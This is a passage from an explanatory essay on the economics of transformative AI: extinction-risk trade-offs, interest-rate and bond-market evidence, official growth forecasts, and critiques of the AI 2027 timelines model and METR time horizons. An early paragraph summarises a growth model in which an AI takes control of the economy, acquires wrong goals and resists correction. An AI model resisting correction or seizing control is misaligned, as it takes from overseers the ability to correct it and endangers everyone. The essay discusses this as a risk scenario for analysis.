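All these wage calculations assume that people survive. Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* uses a growth model to weigh faster growth against the risk that AI kills everyone. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, he found that explosive growth is worth the danger only if people expect AI to lengthen their lives greatly, or if their well-being rises nearly logarithmically with consumption, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds roughly the same amount of well-being, however rich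 they already are.

Growiec and Prettner extend this to an AI that takes control of the economy. One of their scenarios puts Kulveit's AI consumer into ordinary growth equations. The AI solves the textbook problem of how much to consume and how much to invest, but what it consumes is of no use to people, and output grows even though everyone is dead.

Disaster in their model takes up to four steps. Transformative AI has to arrive, take over, and either have the wrong goals from the start or acquire them later and resist correction. Putting each step at 50 percent gives a 19 percent chance of doom. Growiec and Prettner don't try to estimate the real figure. They ask how much risk a planner who cares about everyone's well-being would accept in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. Well-being is

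$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where $C$ is consumption divided by the minimum needed to live, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption stops mattering. When $\theta$ is above one, well-being has a ceiling. The planner accepts any extinction risk below $1 - W_0/W_A$, where $W_0$ is total future well-being without transformative AI and $W_A$ is the total with an AI that works as intended.

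In their main case, with $\theta$ at 1.5 and the future discounted at 3 percent a year, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. They stress that the answer is extremely sensitive to $\theta$. It is also very sensitive to the minimum consumption needed to live. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. The last column below repeats the calculation with a minimum of $1,000.

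| $\theta$ | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | With a minimum of $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Raising the minimum from $1 to $1,000 increases the main result about thirtyfold. With a $1 minimum, people today already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that consumption could ever give them, so growth can add almost nothing. With a $1,000 minimum, they have 85 percent.

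The higher figure is easier to believe. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that people would value one extra year of life at about $20 million, whereas US agencies value a whole life at about $10 million. Even the $1,000 version implies a value of about $22 million for 40 years of life, so matching the agencies' figure would raise the acceptable risk further.

Their warning still holds in a weaker form. They report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of doom at about 10 to 25 percent. The planner with $\theta$ at 1.5 would still reject that risk, but one with $\theta$ at 1 would go ahead. The comparison also assumes that the only alternative to risky AI is no transformative AI at all, and a planner who could wait for better safety research would accept less risk.

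Standard economic equations can easily include extinction, but the answer ranges from one in a hundred thousand to near certainty, depending on values that economists infer from how people handle much smaller risks. As Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, nobody knows whether a person's caution about losing some income is a guide to how humanity should treat its own survival.

Estimates of how much to spend on safety fall in a narrower range. Jones at first found the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", according to DT Next. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent risk from AI would justify spending about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 0.7 percent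 a year for two decades. Valuing each life at $10 million instead gives about 5 percent a year, if the spending works.

In the full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he tries, even if future generations count for nothing. Growiec and Prettner get much larger numbers. With $\theta$ at one, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This result assumes an economy growing 30 percent a year, where even after that cut, people would be back to today's consumption in about seven years.

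Other economists are now modelling the choices that companies and governments face. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites four papers from 2026, on subjects such as cooperation against catastrophe and how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how well safety research will work. That uncertainty affects the spending estimates more than the value of a life does. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, while an estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at around $50 million in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but even if a life were worth a tenth of the official figure, Jones's method would imply spending far more than that. It would imply spending much less only if the extra money did very little to improve safety.

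## Do investors and official forecasters allow for a transformation?

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong, so bond prices may be better evidence of what people really expect. In a January 2023 post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors thought transformative AI was near. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so fewer would be willing to lend and borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

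### The interest-rate test

The argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

$r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth people expect in their consumption. $\rho$ covers impatience and the yearly chance of dying, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When $\gamma$ is one, a dollar is worth about 10 percent less to someone who is 10 percent richer, so a lender who expects to be that much richer next year needs about 10 percent interest to break even. A rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent then adds 8 percentage points to the real rate. The table sets $\rho$ at 1 percent.

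| Growth people expect | Real rate, γ = 0.5 | Real rate, γ = 1 | Real rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 4.5% (Moll and Imas's baseline) | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The three economists' follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), estimated $\gamma$ from forecasts and bond yields in up to 89 countries. The estimates ran from 0.2 to 1 and averaged about 0.5. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other forces matter far more in ordinary times.

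Investors can't know when transformative AI will arrive, so the post also included a model in which it has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year and a 15 percent chance that everyone dies.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
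| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In each row, the addition is close to the average yearly chance that AI arrives. Investors want compensation for that chance, much as they would for the chance of a default, because a bond's payout is worth almost nothing to them if AI has made them extremely rich or killed them. The predicted rate depends little on which of the two happens, rising only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent when the chance of extinction, if AI arrives, goes from zero to certainty.

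By the same reasoning, a 5 percent chance of a transformation in the next 30 years would add less than 0.2 points to a 30-year rate, too little to distinguish from the other things that move bonds. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't think a transformation is likely soon, but not that they ignore the possibility.

### Why have real rates risen?

At the end of 2022, 30-year US government bonds yielded 1.6 percent after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea of transformative AI within ten years. That real yield has since doubled. The German markets article *US-Anleihen* (2026) puts it at 3.19 percent on 23 November 2026 and reports that the 10-year real yield had risen by about a percentage point in a year. The 10-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to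 2.91%* (2026). At an auction in November, the Treasury paid its highest real yield on 10-year bonds since July 2002, as *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports.

If AI explained the whole rise in the 30-year yield, the model would imply about a one in four chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A 50 percent chance within ten years would require a real yield of around 8 percent, so investors as a group still don't think it is that likely. A rise of 1.6 points would also fit a much milder change, such as investors coming to expect growth of 4 or 5 percent.

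But there are plenty of other explanations. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after President Trump's tariff announcement and again after the start of the US-Iran war. In mid-November the 10-year real yield rose a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days while expected inflation barely moved. A second German article, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes this to traders' expectation that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates about four times by September 2027.

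Heavy borrowing may also explain high real interest rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the highest real borrowing costs in over a decade to bond sales by both governments and AI companies. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that US saving and investment data point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit as the cause. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) finds further support in early November, when AI shares fell sharply but long-term yields hardly moved. One week of trading is weak evidence, but it does count against AI as the main cause.

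Even if AI companies' borrowing were the main cause of the rise in real interest rates, the rise wouldn't confirm the interest-rate argument, because borrowing to build data centres pushes up rates whether or not lenders expect to be rich. The level of real rates is therefore much weaker evidence about AI in 2026 than it was in 2022, when rates were low and there was no need to separate the effect of borrowing from that of expected wealth.

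High real rates have also been a false sign of fast growth before. The 10-year real yield peaked at 4.41 percent in January 2000, near the top of the internet boom, and the US economy grew by an average of less than 2 percent a year over the next decade.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A more direct test is how bonds react to AI news. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce such large movements.

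Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around the release. The fall in yields came mainly around the 17 releases for which the date moved earlier, and the other 13 had no clear effect.

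This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for good news about AI. In the simplest model, the average release would have either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

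The economist Caleb Maresca suggests that AI might shift wealth towards people who own shares, while people who hold safe bonds see their wages lose value. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which could push one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent. Maresca can thus get low or high rates depending on how he assumes AI's gains are shared out.

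Another possibility is that AI makes rich people richer, and they save most of the gain. Or faster growth might make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default didn't follow the same pattern.

The finding is also somewhat fragile. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of a release, and there were no quiet periods for comparison. The fall for all releases together is statistically significant over 15 days on each side after correcting for the number of tests, but not over 30 days. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, all 30 would have lowered them by three points, but the 10-year real yield ended 2025 not far from where it had been at the end of 2022.

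*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Bond investors probably react to AI news, but nobody can yet tell from their reaction whether they expect faster growth.

### Can a few believers move the market?

Investors who expect a transformation may be too few to affect prices much. Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of a price as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If people with 5 percent of the wealth saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, and everyone else ruled it out, the 30-year real interest rate would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher.

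People who expect a transformation could try to profit by betting against long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone, and they doubt that traders would pass that up. But such a bet can lose money for years before it pays, and a trader who borrowed to make it may have to give up first. It would also pay out when the money was least useful, because everyone would be either rich or dead. Anyone who made the bet at the end of 2022 has done well, since a 1.6-point rise in yields takes roughly 30 percent off the price of the longest inflation-protected bonds, but yields may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

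In March 2026, on Macro Musings' *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms, which may be part of the answer. If AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they get, so they have as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, and also that rates might not rise if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours.

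### What share prices add

The share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than interest rates. Fear of human extinction would raise interest rates but not share prices, because shares are worthless if everyone dies. Investors who expect a transformative AI might also not bid up shares, because governments could seize the profits or a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange could build it.

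Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate investors use to discount them, so it can even lower share prices. The two effects cancel if $\gamma$ is one. If $\gamma$ is two and $\rho$ is 1 percent, a permanent rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent would cut the value of a typical share from 33 times its yearly dividend to 9 times.

A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that chipmakers' share prices are a useful signal, since most of these companies are listed and gain whenever demand for computing rises. Those prices are a good measure of expected chip sales, but they don't show how investors expect the chips to affect the rest of the economy. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear response to model releases in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price.

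Company spending suggests more optimism than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of 7 percent long-run growth on technology firms' investment, but it also depends on their assumptions about later booms. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth and the Economics*, Jessica Wachter compares those assumptions to flipping a coin in each of two years, with a 50 percent chance of another large boom each time. The spending also reflects the views of only a few companies, which have a strong incentive to believe in their own product.

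### Official growth projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, includes a small effect from AI in its forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. This 1 percent gain is almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate for GDP over ten years, and well below most of the OECD's estimates.

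The Trump administration expects 3.0 percent growth a year. Lawder and Cowan report that its officials forecast 3 to 4 percent for 2026, citing investment in factories and AI data centres. Even the optimists in government therefore predict a decade of growth that is good by past standards but far from transformative.

Federal Reserve policymakers mostly debate AI's effect on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe them disagreeing over how AI will affect the natural rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that building AI infrastructure was pushing up demand and inflation, according to *US-Anleihen*. He was describing the current effects of construction rather than any later growth from AI.

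The Fed's best-known treatment of the extreme cases is a chart that the Dallas Fed published in June 2025. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, plots US GDP per person since 1870 and four possible paths to 2050. The first continues the historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In the third, a "benign" singularity ends scarcity and GDP per person rises steeply, while in the fourth, humanity dies out and GDP falls to zero.

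Wynne and Derr wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, and called the modest gain more reasonable. That gain would make people only a few thousand dollars a year richer in 2050. They noted that the views were their own, not the Fed's.

Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complains that the two extreme lines have no model, or even a spreadsheet, behind them. He is right about the lines, which Wynne and Derr themselves label hypothetical, though economists do have models that produce singularities. A bigger weakness is that the chart omits the scenarios in the middle. Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0. Goldman's median of 1.5 points would leave people about 16 percent richer in 2050 than the historical trend would, and its top figure would leave them about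 a third richer. The chart also omits the 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

Forecasters can reasonably leave a transformation out of their central forecast if it is unlikely, but institutions can also study outcomes they don't expect. For example, the Fed tests every year whether large banks would survive a severe recession, without predicting one.

By that standard the Fed has at least looked at transformative AI, through the Dallas chart, the Chicago Fed economist's survey and the San Francisco Fed's seminar with Jones, though these are mostly the work of individual economists. CBO's published alternatives are much narrower. Its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four scenarios, all chosen because they would increase the deficit. The worst adds $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, or less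 than 2 percent. A productivity boom would normally shrink the deficit, so it is unlikely to be among the four.

A boom could still strain the budget at first. If Chow and colleagues are right, interest rates would rise as soon as investors expected faster growth, so the government would pay more interest on its new debt before the extra tax revenue arrived.

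## How well tested are the models that predict a transformation?

Economists who leave a transformation out of their forecasts can reply that nobody has validated the models that predict one. Outsiders have examined one of those models in unusual detail. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI can do all of a leading company's coding by early 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year. The model mainly forecasts when AI will be able to replace the company's programmers. It doesn't forecast GDP, so even a perfectly accurate date wouldn't settle the arguments about weak links and adoption.

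### How METR measures time horizons

The model starts from a measurement by METR, which tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The AI models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each AI model's success rate, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is that AI model's time horizon.

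A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. Horizons are much shorter if AI has to be reliable. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025), which explains AI 2027's model, cites METR's finding that requiring 80 percent success cuts the horizon to a fifth of its length. The last two rows of the table extend the same curve.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
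|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as the others. If so, a stricter standard delays the date when models reach a given horizon but doesn't change the trend. With horizons doubling every 4.5 months, the 99 percent horizon would trail the 50 percent one by nearly three years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* warns that horizons at 90 percent also depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

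The choice of tasks also affects the horizon at 50 percent. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Most were hacking contests and machine-learning jobs, which OpenAI deliberately trains its coding models to do. If the horizon depended on those 14 tasks alone, a model that solved nine instead of seven would have almost twice the horizon. METR also uses its shorter tasks, so the real effect is smaller. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose a lot.

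Most of the tasks also suit AI because a program can score the answers. When METR judged the work as a whole instead, AI's performance dropped substantially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also acknowledges that even the revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and in November 2026 METR reported that AI's research abilities were getting harder to measure. Forecasters most need figures for tasks that last weeks or months, but these are the hardest to collect because somebody has to spend that long on each task.

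### How AI 2027 turns a time horizon into a date

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading company will have what they call a superhuman coder, an AI that does coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. In March 2025 the best 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes, and they assume that the next doubling takes 4.5 months. If each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

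$$t = 4.5 \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \text{ months}$$

Lifland thinks a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years on tasks like METR's, which is a little over 16 doublings away. Jurkovic thinks six weeks is enough, which is ten doublings away. The table shows how many months it would take from March 2025 to reach each horizon.

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | To ten years | To six weeks |
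|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 37 | 29 |
| The same time | 45% | 73 | 45 |
| 10% more time | 10% | 168 | 71 |

The forecasters then add about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release. They also assume that AI speeds up its own development along the way, which brings all these dates forward. A program repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges.

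With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date was August 2027, and its 80 percent range ran from late 2025 to 2039. In the model, 2027 was one of the most likely single years. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and that of three professional forecasters was 2033.

Lifland puts more weight on a more complicated method. It starts with the date at which AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work, such as the need to handle huge codebases. Lifland's middle estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 rate, compared with about 75 for the professional forecasters.

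Most of these estimates are guesses. For example, to estimate how long AI would take to become able to work without automatic feedback, Lifland had a chatbot multiply several rough ranges together and kept the result (0.8 to 45 months) because it seemed about right.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model and its code. The AI Futures Project replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

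titotal's main target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time. The doubling times add up to a finite total of 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 wherever it starts. Suppose AI's horizon in March 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes. With steady doubling, reaching ten years would take 44 months longer. On this curve it would take only five months longer.

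The date depends far more on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. With Lifland's other inputs, a ten-year horizon is 51 months away if each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, 37 months at 10 percent and 28 months at 15 percent. The first version of the model fixed this reduction at 10 percent, with no range.

The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because a much weaker AI would take longer to double its horizon. This answers the one-second example well, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 5, 10 and 15 percent.

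The paper gives two reasons for expecting doublings to get faster. The first is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which steady doubling would never reach. The second is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task should need little extra skill to handle a 2,000-year one.

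Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes when the doublings would start to get faster. The authors accept that horizons could conceivably double at a steady pace until they reached several months and only then shoot up. Lifland tried to estimate the speed-up from experience of coding, without looking at what the answers would imply for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested that each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30 percent. The authors settled on 8 percent for their next model, partly because 30 percent fitted past data poorly.

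titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the horizons of older AI models. The steepening curve did so badly. The authors traced much of the problem to a programming error in how AI speeds up research. In one example, the formula they had intended has research running at 1.87 times its normal speed halfway to the superhuman coder, but the program used 3.06. Correcting this moved the median date back by nine months. It also made the steepening curve fit the past much better and steady doubling fit it worse. The authors say the good fit was luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

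The more complicated method had a different flaw. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best people in 2026. But the simulation instead used ranges that the forecasters chose by judgement, and Lifland's ran to January 2031. The authors accept that they combined the parts of this method badly.

The corrections prompted by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and some smaller changes moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The authors paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's claim that the model is bad.

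They are right that 30 percent is still a serious possibility. But METR's data hadn't changed, so the original date depended at least as much on modelling choices and a bug as on the evidence. Other commentators were less critical of the model, though they didn't defend every part of it. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* also calls the curve suspicious, and its writer had set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code.

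### The forecasters' current dates

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old model. The change came mostly from a different treatment of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence.

The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. The group now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which is a slightly lower bar. A company has reached it when it is a leading AI company and would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026.

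In late summer the AI Futures Project acknowledged that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for these forecasts. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about the curve can get vastly different dates. A year earlier, titotal had made similar criticisms. The group still uses time horizons but has added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

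Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that AI could replace these programmers once it makes them 20 times as fast. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A METR study found speed-ups as low as 1.04 times, which METR considers an underestimate. Starting from that figure, the same calculation gives 44 months. It gives 13 months starting from 4 times, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate their speed-up. This method is still an improvement, because researchers can measure today's speed-up but not the horizon that a future AI will need.

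All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because the methods share the rest of the model and the same three people chose the inputs for each. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the result of the simple speed-up calculation.

The AI Futures Project's current dates are mostly in charts on its website. One reader of its blog quoted Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive work as November 2028. The reader also noticed that his median for AI that can fully automate AI research was a month later, although that AI should come first. For the automated coder, the speed-up method alone gave a median of October 2027 and an 80 percent range from November 2026 to May 2031.

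These dates are now conditional forecasts. In 2026 the group decided to predict what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically possible and governments don't slow it down, so quoting the dates as plain predictions leaves out that condition.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE instead begin with an estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI, based on comparisons with the human brain. They then estimate how much less computing power would be enough to train an AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. Between those two levels, AI gradually takes over research on software and chips, which sets off the research loop. In GATE, rising output also pays for more chips.

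The results depend heavily on the computing needed for AGI and on the size of the gap between 20 and 100 percent. Forecasters have good data on how fast computing power has grown, but none on these two inputs, because nobody has built an AGI. The third important input is how much extra research improves software, which economists can roughly estimate from past progress.

Suppose that more computing power and better software together multiply AI companies' effective computing power by ten each year. If AGI requires 1,000 times less than a forecaster thinks, it arrives three years earlier, not counting any feedback from AI research. Errors of that size are easy to make. In the reply to titotal, Kokotajlo describes a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that put the computing needed to run transformative AI at 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, or at least 100 million times as much. Kokotajlo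 thought this was far too high.

Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing and software have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. Correcting the inputs can therefore move the predicted date of AGI by about a decade, and the predicted economic boom moves with it. GATE's standard settings put AGI in 2034.

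The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record, because around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg were already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. But others used the same approach and got different answers. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. With forecasts this spread out, some were always likely to look good.

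### Do decisions need a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more basic objection in 2024, arguing that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate the risk of an asteroid strike. For AI catastrophe there is no record of similar cases and no accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as personal intuitions expressed as numbers.

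A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Suppose a kind of disaster has a true probability of 0.1 percent. In 300 cases, a forecaster who always says 0.1 percent would expect no disasters, and one who always says 1 percent would expect about three. It would take hundreds of cases to learn which forecaster to believe, and we can't observe hundreds of cases of human extinction.

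A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made much the same complaint about predicted dates for AI. Kokotajlo had lowered his probability of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 23 percent, and the reader called the change meaningless for an event with no precedent. That objection seems fair for a change of two percentage points, but less convincing for the difference between 2 percent and 23 percent.

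Lifland replies that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Law school, for example, costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career. Refusing to think about AGI in effect assumes that it is far away, while avoiding every major commitment because the future is uncertain assumes that it may be close.

He is right, but many decisions need only a crude estimate. If a degree costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay and would add $1 million to later earnings, it is worth taking unless the chance that AI makes it worthless exceeds 70 percent. It makes no difference whether that chance is 10 or 30 percent. Policies on catastrophic risk are harder to decide, because the estimates people disagree over can lead to different decisions. For example, no one can measure extinction risk well enough to say whether it is above or below Growiec and Prettner's limits on acceptable risk. Narayanan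 and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger for precise trade-offs between growth and extinction than for the decision whether to prepare.

titotal recommended plans that hold up however AI develops, and the AI Futures Project agrees. It adds that such plans must also work if AGI comes within a few years. The group compares its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no one expects a war to follow the script. But a war game can be useful without giving the year of the invasion, and AI 2027 has a year in its title.

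### What would count as a test?

No one can check a model of the first AGI against earlier AGIs. Forecasters can still run a model backwards, as titotal did, and that exposed an error. But a good fit proves little, because METR's data cover only about six years and many curves pass close to the same points. The AI 2027 team agrees with titotal about this.

Near-term predictions are a better test if rival models differ early enough. The next table compares steady doubling with the steepening curve, using Lifland and Jurkovic's starting point and leaving out any speed-up from AI research.

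| Date | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

After one year the difference is so small that solving a couple of extra tasks could account for it. After two years it is nearly fourfold, which should be visible even with METR's small samples, if METR can still find tasks that are long enough. One advantage of AI 2027 is that it makes many predictions like this, so readers can find out within a few years whether it is wrong.

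Economists' long-run models do worse on this point. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation stays so close to the old trend that growth statistics won't be able to confirm or refute it for decades. Their breakdown of growth since 1950 matches the actual total by construction, because the baseline includes whatever growth the machines don't account for. A harder test would be to fit the model to data up to 1990 and see whether it predicts the growth that followed.

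The economists do have much longer records to work with. Several teams have estimated how easily machines replace workers, and the data on research and productivity go back decades. No one has comparable data on the computing needed to train AGI. But long records can't show whether AI will break the pattern. People would see the same 150 years of roughly 2 percent annual growth whether AI were going to change nothing or transform the economy after 2030.

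One way to test any model is to change its inputs and see how much the answer changes. AI 2027's predicted date shifts by years depending on the shape of one curve, and both Acemoglu's estimate and Jones and Tonetti's long-run forecast are very sensitive to their inputs. These tests show which inputs matter, but they can miss mistakes in a model's structure. Lifland had given ranges for most of the inputs in the first AI 2027 model, but the largest later change came from rewriting the part about AI research.

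Outside reviewers are more likely to find such mistakes. Open Philanthropy published reviews by academic economists alongside Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. An offer to pay critics led to the discovery of the bug in AI 2027's model, but only after publication. Journal publication doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either, as Arnon's correction to Acemoglu's exposure figure suggests. Outsiders could find both errors because the methods were public.

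## Whose predictions have held up so far?

People who expected fast progress in AI have so far made better predictions about the technology than skeptics have. Predictions about the economy are harder to score, because most aren't due until 2030 or later. US growth has been healthy, but nothing in the statistics looks like a transformation yet.

### Predictions about the technology

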